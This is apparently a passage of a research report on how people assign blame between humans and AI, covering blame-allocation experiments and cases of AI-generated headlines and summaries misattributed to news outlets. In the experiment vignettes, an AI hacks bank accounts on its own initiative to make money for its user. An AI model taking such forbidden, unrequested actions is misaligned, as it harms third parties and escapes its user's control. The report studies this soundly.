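Six years later, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026). Across four studies, a total of 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human. An internal investigation found the team responsible for a mistake but did not establish which member had made it.

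Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two members. In some versions they imagined being the human, and in others they judged someone else. The table shows how many points out of 100 went to the human, or to the first human in an all-human team.

| Study | Participants | Mistake | Person judged | Teamed with an AI | Teamed with a human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
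| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified client finances | Someone else | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 or 14.2 |
| 2 | as above | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients couldn't repay | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | as above | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

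Nyilasy and colleagues give one average as both 64.59 and 65.59. The lower figure is consistent with their other calculations, so the largest difference is probably 13 points, not 14.

In every comparison, people assigned the human more responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human teammate, even when they were judging themselves. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. The AI still received a substantial share of the responsibility. In the first study, participants with an AI teammate kept 47.8 of 100 points for themselves on average and assigned slightly more than half to the AI. When they judged someone else, they assigned about 35 points to the AI.

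Nyilasy and colleagues explain the difference by perceived autonomy, meaning how free each member seems to choose its own actions. People assume that an AI works within instructions and limits set by others. They therefore see the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled the decision, and assign that person more responsibility. In the second study, participants also used a slider to divide autonomy between the two members. They gave the human about 70 points when the other member was an AI and 53 when it was a colleague. In the researchers' statistical model, this difference in perceived autonomy accounts for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point rise in the human's responsibility, leaving more than half of the effect unexplained.

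The studies also tested two other explanations. The third study found no sign that working with an AI threatens people's sense of their own worth and leads them to claim responsibility to feel needed. The fourth tested whether people hold the AI less responsible because they think it has less of a mind. Participants did rate the AI as much less capable of things like planning and telling right from wrong, but these ratings didn't predict how they divided responsibility.

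The autonomy explanation is plausible, but these studies did not test it properly. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, and some may have rated the human as freer because they had just held the human responsible. Varying how much freedom the AI had would have been a more convincing test. All four studies also used the same kind of short, invented story about bank loans. The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly fix their predictions and analyses in advance. Chance results are more likely without preregistration, but a similar difference in four separate samples makes chance an unlikely explanation.

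Another problem is that the slider had only two ends, so participants couldn't blame the bank that chose to use the AI or the company that built it. Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the sensible answer when nobody knows who made the mistake. Killoran and Park (2026) would presumably disagree. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, they argue that an AI can't be responsible at all, because responsibility requires moral understanding and the capacity to make amends. If they are right, the 35 points on the AI belong to people the slider left out, and moving all 35 to the loan officer would be a mistake.

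### When the AI chose the harmful means

In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants knew who had done what. Fifty people read the first story, in which a user asked an AI to make money and the AI did so by hacking into bank accounts, which the user had not suggested. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less. On average, they gave the AI 78 and the user 45.

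Further experiments changed who chose the hacking and who carried it out, including versions in which an AI instructed a human.

| What happened | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human asked for money, AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| Human ordered the AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| AI chose both the aim and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI asked for money, human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |
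| AI ordered the human to hack | 87 | 57 |

The party that both chose the hacking and carried it out got more of the blame. When one party ordered the hacking and the other obeyed, the human got more of the blame, whether they gave the order or followed it. If the AI had chosen to hack and done it itself, it made almost no difference whether it had also come up with the aim of getting money. Following orders reduced the AI's blame much more than the human's. An AI that hacked on a human's orders averaged 47, while a human who did the same on an AI's orders averaged 87, presumably because participants thought the human could have refused.

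The user who asked only for money still got 45 to 50 points, a lot for someone whose request was harmless. Participants may have thought the user should have supervised the AI. If so, they were again judging by the ability to prevent harm.

People blamed the user less when Carro and Lagnado added to the story a developer who had skipped safety tests. In another version, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, and the user's blame rating fell from 50 to 28. The user's own conduct was the same in both versions as in the original. People seem to divide blame among the parties even when the rating scales don't require it.

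An AI that hacks bank accounts unprompted is an extreme example, far from a typical fault on a web page. Still, these experiments have an advantage over the loan studies because the researchers varied the AI's freedom to choose and found that blame changed with it.

### Where blame goes when the AI can't have it

A court can't make an AI pay damages, because an AI is not a legal person. In a preregistered experiment, Nguyen and colleagues studied how jurors reassign the blame they would otherwise put on the AI. Each participant received two of four cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Then they learned that the AI could not bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.

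At the first attempt, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so more often in the manuscript and data cases, in which the deploying company had helped to cause the harm, than in the other two. This produced 97 judgements in which the AI's share had to go somewhere. Three jurors in the manuscript case began with identical figures and then diverged:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
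|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | excluded |
| Juror B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | excluded |
| Juror C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | excluded |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Juror B increased everyone else's share in proportion. Juror C blamed the victim and the user considerably more, and the company less.

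How often blame "leaked" to the victim or user depends on whether cases like Juror B's count. If the company should have absorbed everything, they do, and blame leaked in 73% of the 97 judgements. If scaling up in proportion is neutral, only cases like Juror C's count, and the figure is 27%. The lower figure better measures changes of mind, because Juror B's view of how the three parties compare stayed the same. Cases like Juror C's make up 26 of the 389 judgements in the analysis, or about 7%.

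All the jurors were told that the AI couldn't bear fault, so there was no comparison group that simply answered twice, and some of the change between rounds may have been ordinary second thoughts. Even so, the experiment is a reason for caution about the loan studies and the chat study, which measured how much people blame an AI when it is one of the available answers. A newspaper reader who wants to complain to someone, or get someone sacked, is in a position more like the second round, where jurors could blame only people and companies.

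### Who thinks a machine can be blamed?

The jurors disagreed about whether an AI could be at fault, as had people in earlier research. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people, using stories in which an AI turned down a job applicant or misjudged a patient in an emergency room. Participants rated the AI, its developer and its user separately, and put a lot of blame on the developer and user. When the AI openly gave the person's sex as the reason for its decision, participants blamed the developer clearly more but the AI barely more.

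How much participants blamed the AI depended mostly on whether they thought an AI was a suitable target for blame. Those who thought it was blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans, and the rest didn't blame it. An average can hide this split. For instance, an AI's average share of 16% in the chat experiment may describe hardly anyone, since it combines a few people who blamed the AI a lot with many who wouldn't blame it at all.

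Making an AI seem more human can lead people to blame it more. Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* used real incidents, such as software that added racist tags to photographs, and in some versions gave the AI a name, age, height and hobby. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024), participants blamed an AI considerably more when they saw its mind as more humanlike. This reduced the blame on the company only when participants had to divide blame between the parties, not when they rated each party separately.

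Two of the 2026 experiments don't fully fit Joo's finding. In the loan studies, seeing more mind in the AI had no reliable effect on judgments of responsibility. Among the mock jurors, those who attributed more planning or feeling to AI systems assigned at most slightly more fault to the AI. But Nguyen and colleagues asked about the systems that jurors used in daily life, and the AI in the court case might have seemed quite different. Joo's result is most relevant to products that companies present as characters, where a friendly name could draw blame away from the company that chose it.

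Blaming a machine can be useful, even if Killoran and Park are right that it can't be responsible. They suggest treating such blame as evidence of where an organisation failed. For example, someone who says "I don't know how it works" is pointing to a lack of explanation, and someone who says they couldn't change the system's decision is pointing to a lack of human control. That is sensible advice for whoever investigates the failure, but it doesn't help the person who takes the blame in the meantime.

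### Less credit, the same blame

People who use AI may also get less credit when the result is good. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that negligence is enough for blame, while credit requires some effort, talent or sacrifice. A person who publishes a false claim without checking it is at fault no matter how little work they did. When an AI does most of the work, its user can therefore claim less credit for a good result but is no less to blame for a bad one. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes this as "losing on both sides".

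*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea in a preregistered experiment with 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore. A character called Robin wrote a blog post without AI, with a standard chatbot or with a personalised one trained on Robin's earlier writing. In every version, Robin skimmed the post and published it. The post turned out to contain either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table shows how the ratings differed from those for the post written without AI. An asterisk marks differences too small to rule out chance.

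| Country | Credit, standard chatbot | Credit, personalised chatbot | Blame, standard chatbot | Blame, personalised chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | −18.5 | −4.2* | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| US | −24.7 | −7.2* | +5.5* | +2.7* |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7* | −3.1* | +2.2* |

(A programming error spoiled the handwritten version in Singapore, so there is no comparison for that country.) When Robin used a standard chatbot, he or she received less credit in all three countries but no less blame, and in the UK the blame increased. "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility," one American participant wrote.

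The experiment supports the asymmetry but also complicates it. Robin got more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one even when writing by hand, so a gap between the two ratings isn't evidence about AI. Earp and colleagues also warn that the credit and blame scales may not be comparable. The change in each rating when Robin used AI is better evidence, but it doesn't fit a simple version of the argument. Robin typed no more with the personalised chatbot than with the standard one, yet got most of the credit back, apparently because participants felt the post drew on Robin's own past work. People seem to care how much of the person is in the result, and using AI lowers credit only to the extent that it reduces this.

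The claim that blame stays the same is also open to doubt, because Robin was careless in every version and nobody would expect using a chatbot to excuse carelessness. Carro and Lagnado's user was blamed much less when the AI chose the harmful means than when the user did. An AI user who checks carefully and still misses a well-hidden error might get some sympathy too, but Earp and colleagues didn't test this. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, is suitably cautious and works out what the asymmetry would imply "if that is true".

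The asymmetry between credit and blame isn't obviously unfair to people who did little of the work. They lose no credit they had earned, and they saved themselves the effort. It is unfair to people who used AI lightly, for spelling or a few suggestions, when readers assume the AI did nearly everything. They lose credit for their own work and would still take the blame for a mistake.

### Why the results differ

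Hohenstein and Jung found that a person received less blame when an AI was present, while Nyilasy and colleagues found that a person received more. Both studies asked participants to divide responsibility, so the form of the question can't explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that Hohenstein and Jung added an AI to a pair of people, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues replaced one of the people with an AI.

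Some arithmetic shows how both results could be right. Suppose people divide blame in proportion to how blameworthy each party seems, and that an AI counts for 0.56 of a human. (That is the ratio in the fourth loan study when participants judged someone else: 35.9 points for the AI and 64.1 for the human.) Two equally blameworthy humans get 50% each. If an AI replaces one of them, the remaining human's share is

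1 ÷ (1 + 0.56) = 64%.

If the AI joins them instead, each human's share is

1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.56) = 39%.

The same AI raises a person's share from 50% to 64% in one case and lowers it to 39% in the other. Both results require only that an AI attracts some blame, but less than a human colleague would. No single experiment has tested both arrangements, and the partner in the chat study was far more at fault than the participant, so the figures are only an illustration.

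The AI's weight clearly isn't always the 0.56 found in the loan study. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the AI got about one and a half times as much blame as the user when it had chosen to hack, and 0.55 times as much when it had followed orders. The second ratio is very close to the loan study's. This could be a coincidence, since one study divided blame and the other rated it separately, but it is what we would expect if people who don't know which team member made a mistake assume that the AI was following orders. If so, ambiguity raises the blame on humans because it allows that assumption, and clear evidence that the AI made the harmful choice rules it out.

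How an organisation describes the AI's role should then strongly affect who gets blamed. Killoran and Park discuss a lawsuit in which families allege that UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, used an algorithm to deny patients care that their doctors had approved. The company denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. The experiments suggest that the public will put more blame on the reviewers if it accepts the company's account, and more on the algorithm and the company that relied on it if it accepts the families' account. Nyilasy and colleagues similarly expect their effect to reverse when an AI has broad authority or its human teammate has to follow a fixed procedure, though they haven't tested this.

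Whether participants divide blame or rate it separately probably affects the size of the results more than their direction. When participants divide blame, every point they give the AI has to come from someone else, which is why Joo's company benefited from a humanlike AI under one method and not the other. Separate ratings don't remove this trade-off entirely, as the falling blame on Carro and Lagnado's user shows. The results also depend on whom participants can blame. The loan officer might have received much less blame if the bank had been an option.

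### Why none of these people is uninvolved

The people in these experiments all had some part in what went wrong. The chat partner wrote the messages that made the task fail, the loan officer worked on the loans, the AI user gave the instruction, and Robin published a post after barely reading it. They may well get more blame than they deserve, especially if they had little real control, but the argument is mostly over how much blame they should get.

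The victims in the mock-juror experiment come closest to being uninvolved. They hadn't made, ordered or approved the AI's output, but some jurors still shifted blame from the AI to them. However, Nguyen and colleagues wrote the cases so that the victims had contributed to their own misfortune, which gave jurors some grounds for blaming them. In the fake kidnapping, a woman had posted videos that made it possible to clone a voice, and her husband didn't check whether the call was genuine.

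The Guardian's reporter had done nothing comparable. Under the path model, a reader who knew the facts would stop at the question of who caused the harm and would not blame the reporter. Readers can get past that question only through misattribution or spillover, and participants in these experiments had little occasion for either because the stories identified everyone. The loan studies are therefore no basis for predicting that a reporter whose article appears beside a faulty AI poll will get 64% of the blame, or any other particular share.

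The autonomy explanation may still apply to such pages. If people assume that an AI only does what someone tells it to, they will look for that person, and on many pages the only person they can find is the one named in the byline.

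## What has happened in news feeds, summaries and search results?

Google Discover is a feed of articles to the left of the home screen on many Android phones and on the front page of the Google app. Each item is a card with a picture, a headline and the publisher's name. Publishers depend heavily on Discover. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search* cites an analysis of more than 400 publishers in which Discover's share of their visits from Google rose from 37% to about 68%.

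In late 2025 Google began putting AI-written headlines on some of these cards, above articles by people who had no say in the wording.

### AI headlines in Discover

The headlines grew out of an earlier feature. Google's *New AI-powered features help you connect with web content* (2025) announced in October that Discover would show short AI previews of trending topics to users in the US, South Korea and India. Users could expand a preview to read more or follow its links to articles.

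In early December The Verge reported that some users were seeing AI-generated headlines in place of the publishers' own. Most were about four words long. A headline on the technology site Ars Technica began "Valve’s Steam Machine looks like a console" and went on to warn readers not to expect a console's price. Discover replaced it with "Steam Machine price revealed", although the article revealed no price.

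That example appears in *Google's toying with nonsense AI-made headlines on articles like ours*, a complaint by PC Gamer, another affected site. One PC Gamer article was about players of the video game Baldur's Gate 3 who had worked out how to "build an army of unkillable kids". Google's AI-made headline for it was "BG3 players exploit children".

MobileSyrup's *Google Discover experiment replaces news headlines with misleading AI-generated ones* reports that the AI label appeared only when someone tapped "See more". The label read "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" and left it unclear whether AI had written the headline, the summary below it or both. Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025) notes that Google also did not disclose that it, not the publisher, was behind the headlines. A reader who found the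 label could therefore still have concluded that PC Gamer was using a chatbot to write its headlines.

Google told The Verge that this was "a small UI [user interface] experiment for a subset of Discover users" and that the new design changed "the placement of existing headlines" to make topics easier to digest. That described poorly what users saw, because "BG3 players exploit children" was not an existing headline that Google had moved. PC Gamer also complained of a double standard. Google tells publishers not to promise in a headline something that the article doesn't deliver, and sites that break its rules may rank lower in its results.

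### From experiment to feature

By late January 2026 Google was calling the AI headlines a feature. In *Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*, Sean Hollister (2026) reported for The Verge that the worst clickbait had become rarer on his phone and the headlines were no longer limited to about four words, but many were still wrong. One announced the arrival of a handheld games console that had been on sale since 2024. Another was about one company's 3D screens but linked to an article about another company's screens.

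The most serious example was "US reverses foreign drone ban", which linked to an article on the technology site PCMag. The US had not reversed the ban. One government department had dropped its own plan to restrict foreign drones because another agency's action had made it redundant. PCMag's reporter, Jim Fisher, had explained this in the article and warned readers that some headlines elsewhere were misleading about it. Google's AI then put the same false claim above his work. "It makes me feel icky," Fisher told Hollister.

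Google said that these headlines belong to AI overviews of topics that several sites have covered. It argued that each one therefore draws on many sites' coverage and "is not a rewrite of an individual article headline". 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’* reprints the full statement.

Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explains how to recognise a card that leads to Google's AI summary. The top of the card shows up to three outlets' icons and a label such as "Android Authority +11", whereas an ordinary card names a single outlet. It also has no Follow button. Tapping the headline opens the AI summary, and tapping the outlets' names opens a list of the articles with their original headlines.

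But the large picture comes from whichever outlet Google names first, and tapping it opens that outlet's article. A reader who taps the picture on the drone card expects Fisher's article to say that the ban is over, and learns that it isn't. By then the card is gone, and the names on the screen are PCMag's and Fisher's. Readers could tell that the poll beside the Guardian's report was tasteless wherever they saw it, but they often find out that a headline is false only on the publisher's own page.

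If the headline is a summary of many sites' coverage, as Google says in its defence, then none of those sites wrote it, and Google can't share the blame for it with PCMag. Still, few users are likely to know what "+11" means.

### The test in Search

In March 2026 The Verge reported that Google was also testing AI headlines in its ordinary search results. In the test, a headline that poked fun at how Microsoft was renaming Copilot became "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". According to Search Engine Journal, the results carried no notice that Google had changed the headlines, and the test also covered sites that don't publish news.

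Another rewrite was less silly but more harmful to the writer. A reporter tried an AI tool that its makers advertise as a way to "cheat on everything", and said in the headline that it hadn't helped at all. Google cut the headline down to the tool's slogan and the words "AI tool". heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026) observes that this made a clear criticism of the product sound like marketing for it. A reader who disapproves of cheating could easily think less of the reporter for apparently promoting the tool.

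Google said that the test aimed at "better matching titles to users' queries" and was small and narrow. Search Engine Journal was sceptical, because Google had also called the Discover headlines a small experiment about a month before it made them a feature. By April, however, according to CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026), Google was describing the test in the past tense and had no plans to roll it out, though it expected to run similar ones. It isn't clear how many people saw the rewritten headlines. When heise online searched from Germany on 22 March, two of the affected articles had their original headlines.

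Google has altered headlines in search results for years, its spokesperson told CJR. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of more than 80,000 page titles in which Google had changed 61%, and a later one in which it had changed 76%. Google makes these older changes by rule, with wording taken from the page or from links to it, so the words usually come from a person, often the publisher. With a language model, Google can show an article under words that nobody at the publication wrote. Readers have no way to tell which kind of headline they are seeing.

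### Where the Discover feature stands now

Discover still includes AI features, but since the summer of 2026 publishers have been able to opt out of them. On 3 June the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features and to properly attribute the content it uses. Google began testing an opt-out setting the same day. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* lists "AI Overviews in Discover" among the features a site can leave. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*, reported on 1 September that the setting had reached site owners worldwide.

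A publisher that stays probably doesn't share responsibility for the next false headline, because the setting gives it no practical power to prevent such headlines. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* explains that Google stops linking to an excluded site and stops using its content to write AI responses, but keeps using other sites' content. If PCMag had left before January, its name would not have been on the card, but Google's AI could still have written the false headline that the drone ban had ended and shown it with a competitor's name and picture.

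The setting has other drawbacks. Sites are included by default, so a small publisher that hasn't heard of the setting stays in without deciding to. It covers a whole site or a separately registered part of one, and Google doesn't have to offer control over individual pages until March 2027. A publisher can't ask to stay on a card under its own headline. If it opts out, it also loses any visits the AI features bring, and possibly some others. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* reports data from a firm that tracks news results. When Google showed "Top Stories" for trending US news, it put them inside an AI Overview, the AI summary above the search results, 15.5% of the time. The firm's founder expects publishers that opt out to disappear from those stories too, but Google hasn't confirmed this.

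Google may soon go further. TechSpot's *Google's internal roadmap turns Search into a "personal knowledge agent"* (2026), which relies on Business Insider's reporting, describes a document that Google's head of search sent to some employees in October. The document proposes a Discover "driven by AI", in which people could follow events "even if no one has written about the topic before". An item with no article behind it would not expose an uninvolved reporter to blame, but that risk would return if Google added pictures from, or links to, articles on similar topics.

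### Apple's false news alerts

Apple put an AI's words under a news organisation's name before Discover did. In December 2024 some iPhone owners received an alert with the BBC's logo that said Luigi Mangione, then accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. This was false, and the BBC had never reported it. Apple's software, Apple Intelligence, had condensed several BBC alerts into one. The other items in the summary were accurate, which probably made the false one more believable.

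A month earlier the same feature had misreported a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, as news of his arrest. In January 2025 it showed a false report under the BBC's name that the darts player Luke Littler had won a world championship final he had not yet played.

Apple marked its summaries with a small symbol, but the only name on the alert was the news organisation's. The BBC complained, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to withdraw the feature. Apple first promised to make it clearer when a text was a summary. Later in January it suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps, and put the remaining summaries in italics. It brought the news summaries back in September 2025, with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning.

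In one respect, the BBC was worse off than a publisher on Discover, because a notification looks like a message from the organisation whose app sent it, and people who read only the alert never see the article that would correct it. If they later hear the truth elsewhere, they will probably remember the mistake as the BBC's. The iPhone's owner had turned on Apple Intelligence, but few people who do that expect it to change the news.

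### Opinion columns and a summer supplement

Unlike the publishers in the earlier cases, the newspapers in the next two presented the AI output to readers themselves. Their own journalists were not involved.

In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times added a feature called Insights to opinion columns and similar articles. Below each article, AI tools from outside companies rated its political leaning, summarised its argument and set out opposing views. The newspaper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, presented this as a way to give readers more perspectives. An unusually full label named the company whose AI had written the text and stated that the newspaper's editorial staff neither created nor edited it.

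Within a day or so, Insights drew criticism for the opposing views it added to a column by Gustavo Arellano about how the Californian city of Anaheim threw members of the Ku Klux Klan off its council a century ago. The AI's text included a note that some local accounts had treated the Klan of the 1920s as a response to social change more than as a movement driven by hate. Many people read this as a defence of the Klan, and the newspaper removed Insights from the column. Arellano disagreed with the critics because he thought the AI had correctly described how local people had played down the Klan's racism.

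The critics were angry at the newspaper and Soon-Shiong, who had chosen the feature, not at Arellano. The union for the newspaper's journalists had objected to publishing AI analysis that no editor had checked. The label may have helped protect Arellano, but there are other explanations. His column was so plainly hostile to the Klan that readers could hardly think he had written the note, and the feature's launch had already been in the news.

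The Chicago Sun-Times case, two months later, involved a longer chain of people. On 18 May 2025 the newspaper included a 64-page summer supplement that it had bought from King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. Ten of the 15 books the supplement recommended didn't exist, though it credited them to real authors such as Isabel Allende. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list and hadn't checked it. The Philadelphia Inquirer had also published the supplement.

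Photographs of the page spread online two days later, and subscribers complained about the newspaper. The Sun-Times replied that its newsroom hadn't created or approved the supplement. Its journalists' union said members hadn't known about it and were disturbed to find AI-generated text printed next to their work. The freelancer publicly accepted full responsibility, and King Features stopped working with him.

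The Sun-Times as a company deserved some of the blame. It had bought the supplement, put its name on it and printed it without anyone there reading it properly, because it assumed that King Features had done so. An editor who looked up the titles would have caught the mistake in minutes. The reporters had no chance to catch it, but they still had to explain themselves to readers, who don't separate the newspaper from the people who work there.

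### Blame on record and blame that publishers expect

The table sets out who did what in the four cases. The last column includes only blame that people are known to have expressed.

| Case | Who made the AI output | Who put it before readers | Names readers saw | Whom people blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's alerts | Apple's software | Apple | The BBC and other outlets | Apple |
| Los Angeles Times Insights | Outside companies' AI tools | The newspaper | The newspaper and the columnist | The newspaper and its owner |
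| Sun-Times reading list | A freelancer using AI | King Features and the newspaper | The newspaper | The newspaper, the freelancer and King Features |
| Discover headlines | Google's AI | Google | The outlets on the card | Google |

Most of this blame was fair. Only the Sun-Times complaints come close to a documented case of blaming uninvolved people, and even there, anger at the reporters is hard to separate from anger at the company, which deserved it. None of the four is as clear an example as the reader who wanted the Guardian's reporter sacked over Microsoft's poll.

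The articles about Discover only predict misplaced blame. In December Android Authority could imagine "more than a few readers getting angry at publications", and in January it wrote that the design might lead readers to blame publishers. PC Gamer asked readers in its headline not to blame its writer. Hollister's first report, which OSNews' *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* quotes, predicted that readers would have torn into The Verge if its own staff had written such headlines. This is probably true, but it concerns headlines written by a publisher's staff, not by Google's AI. None of these articles quotes a reader who blamed a publisher for a headline that Google's AI had written.

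The people making the predictions also have an interest, because they work for publishers that lose visits when a headline is bad. Hollister discloses that The Verge's owner is suing Google over its advertising business. Most of the blame on record in the Discover case comes from journalists who knew how the headlines had been produced and so, unlike other readers, could not blame the wrong party by mistake.

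Still, the lack of complaints from readers is weaker evidence than it may seem. Readers of the Guardian's report could comment on the same page as the poll, where journalists found their remarks. Someone who taps "Steam Machine price revealed" and finds no price will most likely close the page, and perhaps avoid the site next time, without any journalist writing about it. The journalists who spoke to CJR worried more about this slow loss of trust than about angry messages. Jessie Willms, who co-founded a newsletter on how newsrooms use search engines, said that there are "already so many reasons why people don’t trust news organizations".

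Google could test whether readers blame outlets for AI headlines. It could show the same article to some users under an AI headline and to others under the original, then compare how often each group later skips or hides that outlet. Google told CJR that it runs tens of thousands of live experiments a year, but if it has run this one, it hasn't published the result.

### How often AI assistants get the news wrong

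Four incidents can't show how common such faults are. The largest attempt to count them is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The BBC led the research. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the AI assistants ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. They judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

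The researchers found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. About a fifth had major accuracy errors, such as invented or outdated information. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of the answers. These include answers that attribute a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. TV Technology's *Major Study Finds High Levels of Mistakes in AI-Generated News Summaries* reports that the researchers considered such misattribution a particular concern for publishers.

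The averages hide a large difference between assistants. Google's Gemini had a significant problem of some kind in 76% of its answers and a sourcing problem in 72%. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three must have averaged about

(4 × 45 − 76) ÷ 3 = 35%

for problems of any kind, and about 17% for sourcing. So the headline figure of 45% overstates how often a typical assistant in the study went wrong, and Gemini's poor sourcing accounts for most of the excess.

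The assistants had also been improving. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen to 37%, from 51% in an earlier BBC study. The companies have released several generations of models since then, so the 2025 figures may not describe today's assistants. The judges worked for organisations with a stake in the outcome, and they had to use judgement to decide which problems were "significant".

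CJR cites an April 2026 report by The New York Times that one in ten answers in Google's AI Overviews was incorrect. This does not show a fall from the broadcasters' 45%, because that figure also included answers with missing context or bad sourcing. The broadcasters' finding that a fifth of answers had major accuracy errors is a closer comparison, though still a loose one because the questions and products differed. Google answers so many queries that, by CJR's estimate, even one in ten amounts to hundreds of thousands of wrong answers an hour.

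These studies measure errors, not blame. No reader took part in the broadcasters' judging, and the results don't show whether anyone who got a false answer blamed the BBC, the assistant or themselves for trusting it. An error leads to misplaced blame only if the reader discovers it and thinks the wrong party made it. Most people who ask an assistant a question don't check the answer, so many of these errors probably lead to no blame and leave the reader misinformed, which may well be worse. The risk to a publisher's reputation comes mainly from misattributed claims that later turn out to be false, and the study gives no figure for how often readers discover one.

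### The platforms' case

Google mainly argues that people like these features. It told The Verge that the Discover feature "performs well for user satisfaction", and it wrote in June 2026 that people who use its AI features are more satisfied with Search and search more often. By then AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion users a month. When a dozen outlets cover the same story, one card with a short summary is quicker to read than twelve near-identical headlines. 9to5Google also found that one of the AI headlines was a fair, if messy, summary of its article.

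But satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a headline is true. A user who reads that the drone ban is over and scrolls on may be satisfied. Google hasn't published the figures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether users preferred the headlines to the originals or just tapped on them more.

The companies can also say that they labelled their AI output, but the labels were very different. The Los Angeles Times used a disclaimer that specifically said its staff were not involved. Google put its notice behind "See more", so people who never tapped that would not see it. Apple used a symbol, and conceded that this was not clear enough when it promised to make its summaries easier to recognise.

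A third defence is that publishers write bad headlines too. Hollister, who is critical of the AI headlines, gives an example. The entertainment site Screen Rant advertised a free download of a Star Wars game for less than 24 hours, but revealed halfway down the article that there was only one copy to be won, in a contest open only to people in the UK. An AI that replaced such headlines with accurate ones would help readers, but Google's system left this one unchanged while replacing accurate headlines elsewhere. The defence would be much stronger if Google applied AI headlines where the originals were misleading.

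Publishers' own use of AI gives readers another reason to suspect them. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list, *AI journalism mistakes*, for the trade magazine Press Gazette. The New York Times printed a quotation from the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was actually an AI's summary of his views. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by an author who didn't exist. The Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because their writer had used ChatGPT against its rules. A reader who knows of such cases and sees a garbled headline above a newspaper's article can reasonably guess that the newspaper is to blame. On a Discover card that guess is wrong, but the reader has very little information to correct it.

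## What happens in documents and books written with AI?

On a Discover card, the AI's headline and the reporter's article are separate pieces of text. When a person and an AI write a document together, their work mixes within single sentences, and after a few rounds of editing the text no longer shows who wrote which part.

In an invented example, a charity worker writes, "Donations may have fallen because of the bad weather." A chatbot tightens the paragraph and returns "Bad weather cut donations." A colleague adds a figure, and the published report reads "Bad weather cut donations by 8%." Donations did fall by 8%, but nobody at the charity knows why. The charity worker suggested the weather as a cause and the colleague supplied the figure, but the chatbot presented the guess as fact, mostly by removing the word "may". Readers of the report can't tell that the word was removed.

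The writer named in the byline is still responsible for the whole report. That writer chose to use AI, so misplaced blame is more likely to fall on a colleague, people quoted in a document, or an author whose publisher added AI text without asking.

### Writers who feel less responsible

An early experiment tested whether AI help changes writers' willingness to answer for faults. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) had 379 people in the US write a short essay or story. Participants could take $3 to write alone, or a randomly chosen sum between $1.50 and $4.50 to write with ChatGPT. Some were offered ChatGPT only to polish their own sentences, while others were offered a first draft from ChatGPT and would direct the revisions and decide on the final text. People were willing to give up about $0.85 for a draft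 but only $0.10 for polishing.

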